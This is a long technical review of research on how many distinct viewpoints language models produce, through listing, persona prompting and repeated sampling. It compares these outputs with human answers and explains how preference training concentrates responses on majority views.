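The experiment covered four tasks. GPT-4 gave opinions on 200 social norms and on 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate. It also argued that each of 200 texts was or wasn't hate speech, and wrote continuations for 200 short stories.

| Task | Answers | Median clusters | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 8 | 17 |
| | Disagree | 7 | 16 |
| Debate claims | Agree | 7 | 17 |
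| | Disagree | 7 | 14 |
| Hate speech labels | Hate speech | 4 | 14 |
| | Not hate speech | 5 | 16 |
| Story continuations | All | 20 | 47 |

The researchers conclude that the more subjective a task is, the more perspectives a model can produce. This is plausible for hate speech, where the counts are clearly lower than for norms. Stories are harder to compare with norms, because GPT-4 had to divide its 20 opinions on a norm between two sides, while all 20 continuations of a story count together. The two sides of a norm add up to about 15 clusters, which isn't far from 20.

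### What a cluster is

"It's good to be a hard worker" was one of the social norms. The published examples include three of GPT-4's opinions on each side, with these criteria:

- **Agree:** productivity, success, goals
- **Agree:** fulfillment, achievement, self-esteem
- **Agree:** resilience, determination, hardiness
- **Disagree:** work-life balance, burnout, stress
- **Disagree:** leisure, family, health
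- **Disagree:** peace of mind, contentment, restfulness

Suppose the grouping step merges success, goals and achievement, and also merges resilience, determination and hardiness. The three agreeing opinions then yield five clusters. Someone who thinks hard work brings both success and self-esteem holds one view but would add two clusters. This is also how 20 story continuations could produce as many as 47 clusters.

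The clusters are therefore groups of reasons, or of parts of reasons, rather than stances, since there are only two stances and the researchers asked for both. The number of clusters isn't comparable to OvertonBench's average of about eight views per question, which counts groups of people across all sides.

The grouping is also uncertain. Two annotators checked 1,159 clusters and judged, on average, that 81% contained only words with similar meanings. Some of the bad clusters combined opposites, such as "distractions" and "concentration", and others combined different aspects of a broad theme, such as mental and physical health. These errors make the count too low. The annotators didn't check for the opposite error, where GPT-4 puts two words for the same idea into separate clusters, which would make the count too high. It's unclear which error is larger.

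### Whether eight is a limit

The experiment can't establish whether a median of seven or eight clusters per side is close to everything GPT-4 could say about a norm, because it capped each list at 20 opinions across both sides. On all but one of the 200 norms, GPT-4 gave equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing opinions, so a full list has about ten per side. Hayati and colleagues concede that the curves may not seem to have leveled off by then. They tried lists of 30, 50 and 100 opinions in a pilot but didn't report the results, citing the cost of running every combination of settings.

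A simple calculation shows how much depends on the cap. If a model draws $n$ criteria at random from a pool of $K$ equally likely ones, the expected number of distinct criteria is

$$K\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right).$$

With ten opinions, one criterion each, and a pool of 20, the formula gives 8.0, so a model with 20 distinct reasons to draw on would get the same score as GPT-4. But GPT-4 often named two or three criteria per opinion. If it named 25 criteria in total and they formed only eight clusters, the same formula would put the pool at barely more than eight. In that case, either the model was repeating criteria or the grouping was too coarse. The median alone doesn't show which of these cases is true.

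The prompt also affects how many opinions a model lists. In the earlier experiment, the researchers asked for as many opinions as possible. GPT-4 gave 6.8 on average without a worked example and 9.9 with an example that contained ten, so the instruction alone evidently didn't make it list everything it could. With the same example, Llama 3 gave 10.0 and GPT-4o 10.1. Averages this close to ten suggest that the models were mostly copying the example's length, although Hayati and colleagues write that the example didn't influence the number of opinions, because models sometimes gave fewer than ten.

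### GPT-4 and human writers

For comparison, the researchers paid crowdworkers to write opinions on 100 of the norms and all 67 debate claims, with at least three opinions on each side regardless of their own views. GPT-4 extracted the criteria from these opinions and grouped them into clusters. On norms, the human opinions had 9.2 clusters on the agreeing side and 10.0 on the disagreeing side, compared with 8.1 and 7.9 for GPT-4. On debate claims, the counts were 10.6 and 11.0 for people and 7.9 and 8.3 for GPT-4. The researchers describe the model as on par with humans, though the human opinions had more clusters in all four comparisons.

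The human figures apparently combine several people's answers. For the 100 norms, 60 workers each handled five statements, which comes to three workers per statement. When Hayati and colleagues varied the number of people, one person tended to produce fewer clusters than GPT-4, while two or more together tended to produce at least as many.

Effort partly explains this result. Workers had to write at least three opinions per side, while the model wrote about ten. The base pay was $2 for at least 30 opinions, or less than seven cents each, with a bonus for writing more. A person with an hour to think about one norm might do much better. Of the 60 workers, 47 identified as white and 45 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, so a more varied group might also have produced more clusters.

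The quality of the human opinions is another problem. In the published example, the debate claim is that a child who struggles in grade school is "virtually always the parents' fault". One worker's three "agreeing" opinions all argue against it, citing things like natural differences between children, poverty and learning disabilities. Each is also written as a short label, a colon and a polished explanation, which looks a lot like chatbot output. The researchers banned AI tools and reviewed the responses by hand, but they may have missed some AI-written ones.

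People and models can also give different reasons even when their counts are similar. When rejecting a norm, people most often cited personal growth, followed by cultural norms, communication, privacy and honesty, while the models most often cited freedom and autonomy. On the researchers' measure of overlap in criteria words, GPT-4 matched people 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. These figures may be too high because GPT-4 also chose the words for the human criteria. Hayati and colleagues say they haven't compared the model's opinions with those of a surveyed population, so their counts don't measure coverage or validity.

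### Giving the model a persona

Researchers can also use persona prompting, in which they ask for one opinion at a time and tell the model whose opinion to give. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested this on seven newer models with 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots, on topics such as religion, gender and capitalism.

Yao wrote prompts at five levels of detail. At the lowest level, the model is "a helpful assistant". At the second, it gets a role in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The third level, called "basic", replaces this with a name, age, race, gender, occupation and city. The fourth adds facts such as income, religion and politics, and the fifth adds a life story of about 150 words. Yao had the model answer each question as 20 such personas and compared these answers with 20 from the plain assistant.

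Each level also came in three formats: a single answer, a conversation with two follow-up questions, and a discussion among five personas. Four simple tricks, such as telling the assistant to consider diverse perspectives, brought the total to 19 conditions.

To measure diversity, Yao had a language model extract every separate opinion from the responses, turned each into a vector $x_i$, and computed the mean pairwise distance (MPD):

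$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of opinions. It is the same kind of measure that Hayati and colleagues used for reasons, but with a different text unit and embedding model, so the values aren't comparable. These are the results for single answers:

| Model | No persona | Role | Basic | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
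| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

Telling a model in one sentence to play a particular person raised diversity in every model, while adding more detail to the role increased diversity little further or even reduced it. Telling the assistant to consider diverse perspectives hardly helped, raising diversity by 0.001 to 0.015, compared with 0.028 to 0.085 for a role.

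Yao's follow-up questions also suggest that a model can give many more views after its first list. In one condition, the plain assistant answered a question and then twice received the prompt "What else do you think about this topic?" Five such conversations with DeepSeek contained about 317 opinions per question, which fell into 218 clusters. Twenty separate answers contained slightly more opinions, 328, but only 114 clusters. In all six models that Yao tested this way, the conversations had fewer opinions and more clusters than the separate answers. However, Yao didn't test GPT-4 or ask about Hayati and colleagues' norms.

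Yao's clusters number in the hundreds, while GPT-4 had about eight per side, mostly because the counting rules differ. Yao's algorithm merges opinions if their average similarity is above 0.65. The same 20 DeepSeek answers form 114 clusters at that threshold, 61 at a looser 0.55, and 183 at a stricter 0.75. Changing the threshold can therefore triple the number of "views" counted in the same answers, though small changes leave the rankings of the conditions fairly stable.

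The distance between vectors can also rise when the answers contain no new view. Asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the plain assistant said, among other things, that people misread assertiveness as aggression. A persona with a life story said that girls who speak up in class get called "bossy" while boys get called "leaders". The persona's answer is more vivid and uses different words, but both arguably describe the same double standard.

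In a blinded check, Yao had 27 annotators compare pairs of answers from the same model to the same question, one with a role and the other with the matching basic persona. They judged which answer had the broader range of substantively different viewpoints. In 84 judgments, they picked the answer with the role 38.1% of the time and the one with the basic persona 28.6% of the time, and mostly saw no difference in the rest. This fits the finding that demographic detail doesn't help much, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and the two annotators for each pair agreed only 52% of the time.

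The check doesn't compare a role with no persona, which is the comparison that matters most. The annotators also compared single answers, whereas MPD measures a whole set. In a parallel test, they judged the role broader than the life story more often than the reverse (44.0% against 27.4%), although MPD was higher for the life story in five of the seven models. The difference in their judgments isn't significant either, but it gives some reason to doubt that small differences in MPD reflect differences in viewpoint. Yao acknowledges that implausible or off-topic opinions could raise MPD, and that it doesn't show whether views are as common as in a real population.

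### Simulated citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether personas reproduce a population's opinions. They asked 640 fictional South Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The questions came from two national surveys, so the researchers could compare the personas' answers with real people's.

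They did this with six models, including GPT-6-sol. The table shows the percentage who chose the first position.

| Position and alternative | Survey | GPT-6-sol | Range of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 69–100 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 1–43 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 70 | 97 | 81–100 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 12–71 |
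| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 80–100 |
| More childcare over better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 43–92 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 56 | 11 | 2–11 |
| Easier home loans over reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 16–100 |

Averaged over the eight questions, the models' answers differed from the survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points. For GPT-6-sol, the main model, the gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the full profile, so the life stories didn't help here either. A test with US personas and Pew surveys gave a similar gap of 33 points.

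The personas also lacked the variety of the people they were supposed to represent. In the original questionnaires, respondents picked a first and second choice from a longer list. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex and similar age, education and region picked the same pair 4–8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46–47% of the time. The personas often got differences between groups wrong. When one demographic group favored a position more than another in the survey, GPT-6-sol's personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

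Better profiles might help, but the one test with records of real people isn't encouraging. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens debated whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of survey respondents, including their occupation and the party they supported. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panelists who took a side wanted to resume construction. Among the personas, the figure ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and only one of the six models produced a result statistically indistinguishable from the panel's.

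These are failures of distributional pluralism, but they can also reduce coverage. Almost none of GPT-6-sol's 640 personas preferred higher parental-leave pay, although 39% of people did when choosing between these two options. A developer who used those personas to write candidate answers would almost entirely miss this view. Asking the model for reasons on both sides, as Hayati and colleagues did, would probably have produced it immediately.

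### Listing a view and stating it as its holders would

Listing a view requires knowing only that someone might hold it, but stating it the way its holders do also requires knowing which reason matters most to them and how they would put it. The last objection to hard work that GPT-4 generated was that it can "prevent peace of mind, disrupt contentment, and break restfulness". That counts as a reason, but it's hard to imagine anyone saying it. The crowdworker's objection that working smart can be more effective than working hard sounds much more like something people believe.

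None of the three studies directly tested whether people who hold a view would recognize the model's version as their own. Hayati and colleagues had two students check whether GPT-3.5's opinions fit the statement and the stance. At least 98% fit the stance, which shows only that the opinions made sense. Yao didn't ask teachers whether the simulated teacher spoke for them. Jang and colleagues found that simulated debates produced varied arguments for both sides, and suggest that this may be a better use for personas than predicting public opinion. But they couldn't evaluate this use, because their surveys recorded people's positions but not their arguments. Ratings by people who hold the view, as in OvertonBench, would be a better test.

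A developer can collect candidate answers for preference data by asking a model for several different answers at once, but a rater may reject an answer that states their own view badly. The resulting preference pair would count against a view the rater holds.

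## Repeated sampling: comparing model answers with human answers

Developers usually build candidate sets from independent samples, so the variation among a model's answers to the same prompt matters more to them than its ability to list views. Ideally, the answers would vary as much as people's do.

A model can be good at varying its answers across repeated samples but bad at listing different views in one response, or the reverse. Suppose a question has six acceptable answers. Model A sets out all six in every response, while Model B argues for one picked at random. After 50 samples, Model A has written the same overview 50 times, while Model B has almost certainly argued for every answer. Model B is more useful for preference data because raters can choose the answer they agree with. It also behaves more like a group of people, each of whom mostly gives their own opinion.

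Repeated samples differ because the model picks each next word at random. If it gives word $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability of picking that word is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When one word scores 2 points higher than another, the odds in its favor are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, nearly 800 to 1 at 0.3, and less than 3 to 1 at 2. A higher temperature gives more varied text, but also more nonsense.

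### Fifty responses from each model

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 100 queries from more than 70 models, and described 25 of the models in detail. The queries came from real conversations with chatbots and all have many valid answers, but most aren't contested moral questions. In the full collection of about 26,000 queries, 58% ask for creative content, such as a motto or a product description, and 23% ask for analysis or interpretation (a query can have several labels). The queries therefore probably include some contested questions, but the headline figures average over all the queries.

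For each model and query, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of the 50 responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Random pairs of responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. Their responses to the same query had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

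To measure this overlap, the researchers pooled the 1,250 responses that the 25 models gave to a query and took the 50 most similar to each other. These 50 came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. But this statistic covers only the most similar responses, so it can't show whether the pool also contains rarer answers.

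Jiang and colleagues describe their settings (a temperature of 1, with the least likely words removed) as maximally aggressive. Removing unlikely words makes the samples a little less random than sampling from the model's full probabilities would. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops words that are much less likely than the most likely one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

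### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, starting with the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map and seen two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 more recent models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. They also labeled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, of which 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned anything related to weaving. These responses had one dominant idea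 and many rare ones, which the two-dimensional map had hidden, so the description of two clusters is wrong.

This correction doesn't make the samples look much more varied. Of the 617 new responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. If a developer drew four candidates from these, all four would be about rivers roughly half the time ($0.851^4 \approx 0.52$). However, time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics the researchers tried, which included love, travel and the internet, on most of their measures.

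Their main objection is to the comparison with unrelated prompts. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay about extra oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so their vectors will be far apart. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be closer, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison would use answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

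The researchers identified such pairs in the original responses in two ways. A clustering algorithm separated the responses by their vectors for 50 prompts, and Claude Fable 5 sorted them by their text for 15 prompts. The results were similar:

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.723 | 32% |
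| Same prompt, different ideas (text labels) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt and model, any ideas (min-p sampling) | not given | 61.2% |

So two responses can have a similarity of 0.8 even when one is about a river and the other about a thief. Much of the apparent repetition comes from answering the same prompt. The shared prompt doesn't explain all of it, because 61.2% is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas.

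The figure of eight models also lacks a proper comparison, because nobody knows what it would be for 25 varied human writers. If responses from the 25 models were completely interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models on average. Eight lies between this and the single model expected if the models had nothing in common.

*Artificial Hivemind* includes no human responses for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might choose that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect, and leave open whether it is real. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautiously worded than the one they quote, and describes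 the comparison with unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale of similarity, "not a matched baseline".

### Changing the prompt

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure shows little about other methods, and that min-p had no demonstrated benefit for diversity. They tested five new wordings of the metaphor prompt. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it.

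All five wordings raised the measured diversity. With the poet prompt, a measure of how many dimensions the response vectors use rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for the whole pool. The number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which isn't statistically significant. This number is the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the share of idea $i$. It equals 3 when three ideas are equally common and is lower when one of them dominates.

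The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses did fall, from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the share of responses that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes both results harder to interpret. The pattern resembles Yao's persona results, in which the distance between vectors could rise without any new view appearing. A developer who judged a prompt only by that distance could end up with the same answers in more colorful language.

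A varied candidate set is of limited use if the reward model favors one kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. Reward models and judge models agreed less with the average human when the responses were of similar quality, or when the raters disagreed with each other. Part of this is unavoidable, because when people rate all the responses in a group nearly equally, the remaining differences between the averages are mostly noise, which no model could predict well. But a reward model still assigns different scores to such responses, and training then pushes towards the higher-scoring one.

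### Comparing with people directly

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* compares models with humans, though it uses different models and tasks. The human responses were 4,000 ideas for what to do with a rope, 1,000 lists of ten unrelated words, and 4,435 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction between 200 and 250 words long. The researchers set aside a random sample of these responses as a reference, then measured how much of it the models covered and how much another human sample of the same size covered.

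The method matches individual responses without sorting them into views. It turns each response into a vector and draws a sphere around every human response in the reference sample. All spheres have the same radius, the median distance from a human response to its 15th nearest human neighbor. A human response counts as covered if at least one model response falls inside its sphere. The share of model responses that fall inside at least one sphere is a rough measure of validity.

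Suppose four people each suggest one use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model generates three uses: lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's lasso idea covers both lasso responses and its swing idea covers the third response, but none of its ideas covers the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three ideas match a human response, so validity is 2/3.

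The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at two temperatures. These are the averages over the five models:

| | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, other people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Validity, temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
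| Validity, temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Validity, other people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

A second group of people covered about 89% of the reference sample, so that is a more sensible target than 100%. At the higher temperature, the models covered 56% to 62% as much as people did. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones in the same family.

Raising the temperature lowered validity, and the researchers suggest that responses outside the circles are arguably less useful. But even at a temperature of 1, the models' responses fell outside the circles less often than people's did. Some human responses are unusual, and a model that never writes anything unusual will miss them. The gap between models and people was widest for the human responses that were least like the others.

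The exact figures depend heavily on the radius. Averaged over all models and both temperatures, rope coverage was 40% of the human level with the standard radius, 21% with a smaller one and 60% with a larger one. It stayed below the human level at every radius in all three tasks.

The human sample comes from many people, while each model's sample comes from a single model. One person who wrote 2,000 Harry Potter stories would repeat themselves too. The results show that sampling one model doesn't replace asking many people, which is what matters for candidate sets, but they don't show that a model produces fewer ideas than one person. In the rope task, the prompt asked for several distinct uses at a time, so those results combine listing with repeated sampling. The fan fiction comparison is also imperfect because the models wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts came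 from a fan fiction site.

Two people and two language models checked 600 pairs of nearest neighbors to see whether closeness meant similarity. It mostly did for rope uses, where they judged 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, against 23% of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they judged only 52% of the covered pairs clearly similar in theme and 32% in events. Results for long answers to contested questions would probably be closer to those for fan fiction. An essay for the death penalty and one against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the method could count one as covering the other.

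### Opinions from crowd discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, a benchmark that is closer to contested questions. Its human answers come from about 1,200 threads on three Reddit forums: AskPolitics, AskEconomics and AITA. On AITA, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

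The researchers cluster the individual opinions from each thread, have a language model match responses to the clusters, and report coverage as recall and validity as precision. They also give each opinion the votes of the comment it came from, so a cluster's total votes show how popular it was on the forum.

In PluralEval, the researchers ask a model once for a list of, say, ten possible opinions on a situation, rather than sampling it repeatedly. One reviewer misread this as ten separate samples, and Mundada and colleagues replied that they had left sampling single responses for future work. PluralEval scores therefore belong with the listing experiments, although the human clusters could serve equally well as a reference for repeated samples.

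The matching is fairly lenient. On 100 pairs, the model agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it matched opinions on the same topic that differed subtly. The sample was balanced, so the model had presumably called about 50 pairs matches. If nearly all of the 20 disagreements were false matches, close to 40% of its matches were wrong, and coverage scores would be considerably too high. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are unaffected because the leniency applies to all of them. That holds only if all models are equally likely to write answers that almost match a human one. Nie and colleagues found a related weakness in PERSPECTRA, where models misread texts that concede a point to the other side before rejecting it.

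PluralEval's clusters seem reasonable. Human annotators preferred them to clusters from another method that uses language models 65.5% of the time. No one has tested whether people perceive responses with higher scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues say such a test would be hard to arrange because a judge would have to know every viewpoint in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view.

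A benchmark's results also depend on whose views it collects. Wu and Bodhwani note that coverage is relative to the viewpoints that the collection process makes observable, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Book reviews are another possible source. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Majer, Šnajder and Tutek sort review sentences by the aspect of the book they discuss, then group reviews that combine aspects in similar ways. This treats a perspective as a combination of points, so a reviewer who makes three points still has one perspective.

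PluralEval reports that models list fewer of the opposing views when the prompt reveals what the user believes. They also get worse at judging which opinions are more popular. On AITA, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt stated a belief. Developers who generate candidate answers from real user messages may want to remove such statements first, at least when they aim to cover every side.

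### Why combining models sometimes helps

If one model's samples are too narrow, a developer can combine several models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study when a group of models can serve a user whom no single model serves well. Let $u$ be the value that the user assigns to each possible outcome, and $U_i$ the value that model $i$ assigns to it. Their condition is that for every outcome

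$$\left| \sum_i w_i U_i + c - u \right| \le \varepsilon$$

for some weights $w_i$, none of them negative, and some constant $c$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. The constant adds the same amount to every outcome, so it never changes which one the user prefers.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults several medical models, each biased towards its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a model, the biases cancel in the average because they favour different drugs. The preference for better treatments remains because the models share it with each other and with the doctor.

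Combining models' answers can't reproduce a person's preference if every model leans the other way. Suppose a person slightly prefers life imprisonment to execution, by 0.1 on some scale. If one model's answers favor execution by 0.5 and another's favor life imprisonment by 0.7, weighting them equally gives the person's preference of 0.1 for life imprisonment. But if both models' answers favor execution, no combination without negative weights can favor life imprisonment, even after adding more models that lean the same way.

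Collina and colleagues tested the condition with public opinion surveys that both people and language models had answered. For each person, they looked for the weighted combination of models whose answers came closest to that person's. Across a wide range of questions, the best combination fit people's opinions better than the best single model did. Some advantage is guaranteed when the same answers are used to choose the weights and measure the fit, because a combination can give all its weight to one model. But the improvement was substantial, which means that the models differed from people in partly different ways.

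They found the same in two artificial tests, on ethical scenarios and film ratings, where the "models" were up to 100 rewordings of one prompt. For the ethical scenarios, the target was a language model given the original prompt. This makes it easy for errors to cancel out, because answers to the reworded prompts are likely to scatter around the answers to the original. Models from different companies may share biases that no rewording would reveal.

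How much averaging helps depends on how correlated the errors are. If $k$ models have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With eight uncorrelated models, the variance falls to an eighth. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by less than a fifth, and adding more models cannot bring it below $0.8\sigma^2$.

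Raters, however, choose among individual responses rather than averages of survey answers, so combining models for a candidate set means pooling their responses and checking whether at least one expresses a given view. If eight models each covered 39% of views independently, together they would miss only $0.61^8$, or 2%, but the eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues pooled missed 31%. Models tend to miss the same views, perhaps partly because some views are hard for any response to represent. Similarly, in the pooling test in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, each added model covered fewer new human responses, and all the models together covered less than a single human sample despite having written more responses. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models on value dimensions and also found them much more alike than people. A developer adding a ninth model should therefore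 look for one that covers views the other eight miss, even if it covers fewer views overall than each of them.

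## Training experiments: how preference training narrows answers

The models in the sampling experiments had already gone through alignment training, so those results can't show how much of the repetition comes from that training. The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect narrower answers, and researchers can test this prediction by training copies of the same model in different ways.

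### How a small majority becomes a large one

For any single prompt, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has an exact solution. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The goal is to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence. The price of drifting is $1/\beta$, which is the notation of Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* A larger $\beta$ therefore means a weaker penalty and stronger training. (In the earlier formulas for reinforcement learning and DPO, $\beta$ was the price itself.)

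At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore equal the same constant $\mu$ for every response:

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) = \mu$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, with the constant chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

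Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For two answers A and B, this means

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}.$$

Suppose 55% of raters prefer A and 45% prefer B. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores A higher than B by $\ln(55/45)$, about 0.20. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability, the odds in favor of A after training are $(55/45)^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the model gives answer A 55% of the time, matching the raters' split. At $\beta = 10$ it gives A about 88% of the time, and at $\beta = 25$ about 99%.

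The same calculation for other splits gives these shares for the majority answer:

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 25 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same amplification directly from the raters' shares. It reports that developers usually choose penalties equivalent to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100, so the first column of the table is far from normal practice.

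The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives A only a 10% chance, training raises it to about 45% at $\beta = 10$ and 94% at $\beta = 25$. With more than two answers, the less popular ones nearly disappear. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the starting model gave all four answers equal probability, training at $\beta = 10$ would give the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the responses.

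These figures assume a perfectly fitted reward and training that reaches the optimal solution, which real training only approximates. The raters' split can also overstate disagreement, since some of the 45% might have accepted either answer, as many of the Malaysian raters in *Hidden Consensus* did. DPO has the same optimal solution in theory, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

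### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested an extreme case where every training example favors the same side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and reviewed by research students. Each question has two reasonable options. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individual choice versus duty to a group, or deference to authority versus equal standing. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, which reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

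Each dimension has two ends, or poles. The researchers trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one towards each pole of each dimension. They used supervised fine-tuning for all three models, and also DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning for Llama-3.1. They held back about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

They then measured how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no perspective. They call concentration on one side in this test default collapse. They also measured steerability, the model's ability to take a given side when asked. For this second test, the prompt described a pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both poles.

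These are the results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the twelve copies. The last column comes from a later repair.

| Test on new questions | Before | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers, default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
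| Written answers, told to take a side (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting values are 50% and 4.00 because they average copies trained in opposite directions. The collapse was just as complete on work and family questions, so the models had learned to favor a value wherever it applied. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

The fall from 88% to 0.9% overstates the loss of ability, because a model that always picks the trained option scores zero even though it follows one of the two instructions on every question. The drop was milder in written answers. When the researchers removed the options and told the model to argue for the side opposed by its training, a judge model's average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the answers still leaned towards the requested side, though less strongly. This written test is more relevant for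 someone who wants candidate answers in prose.

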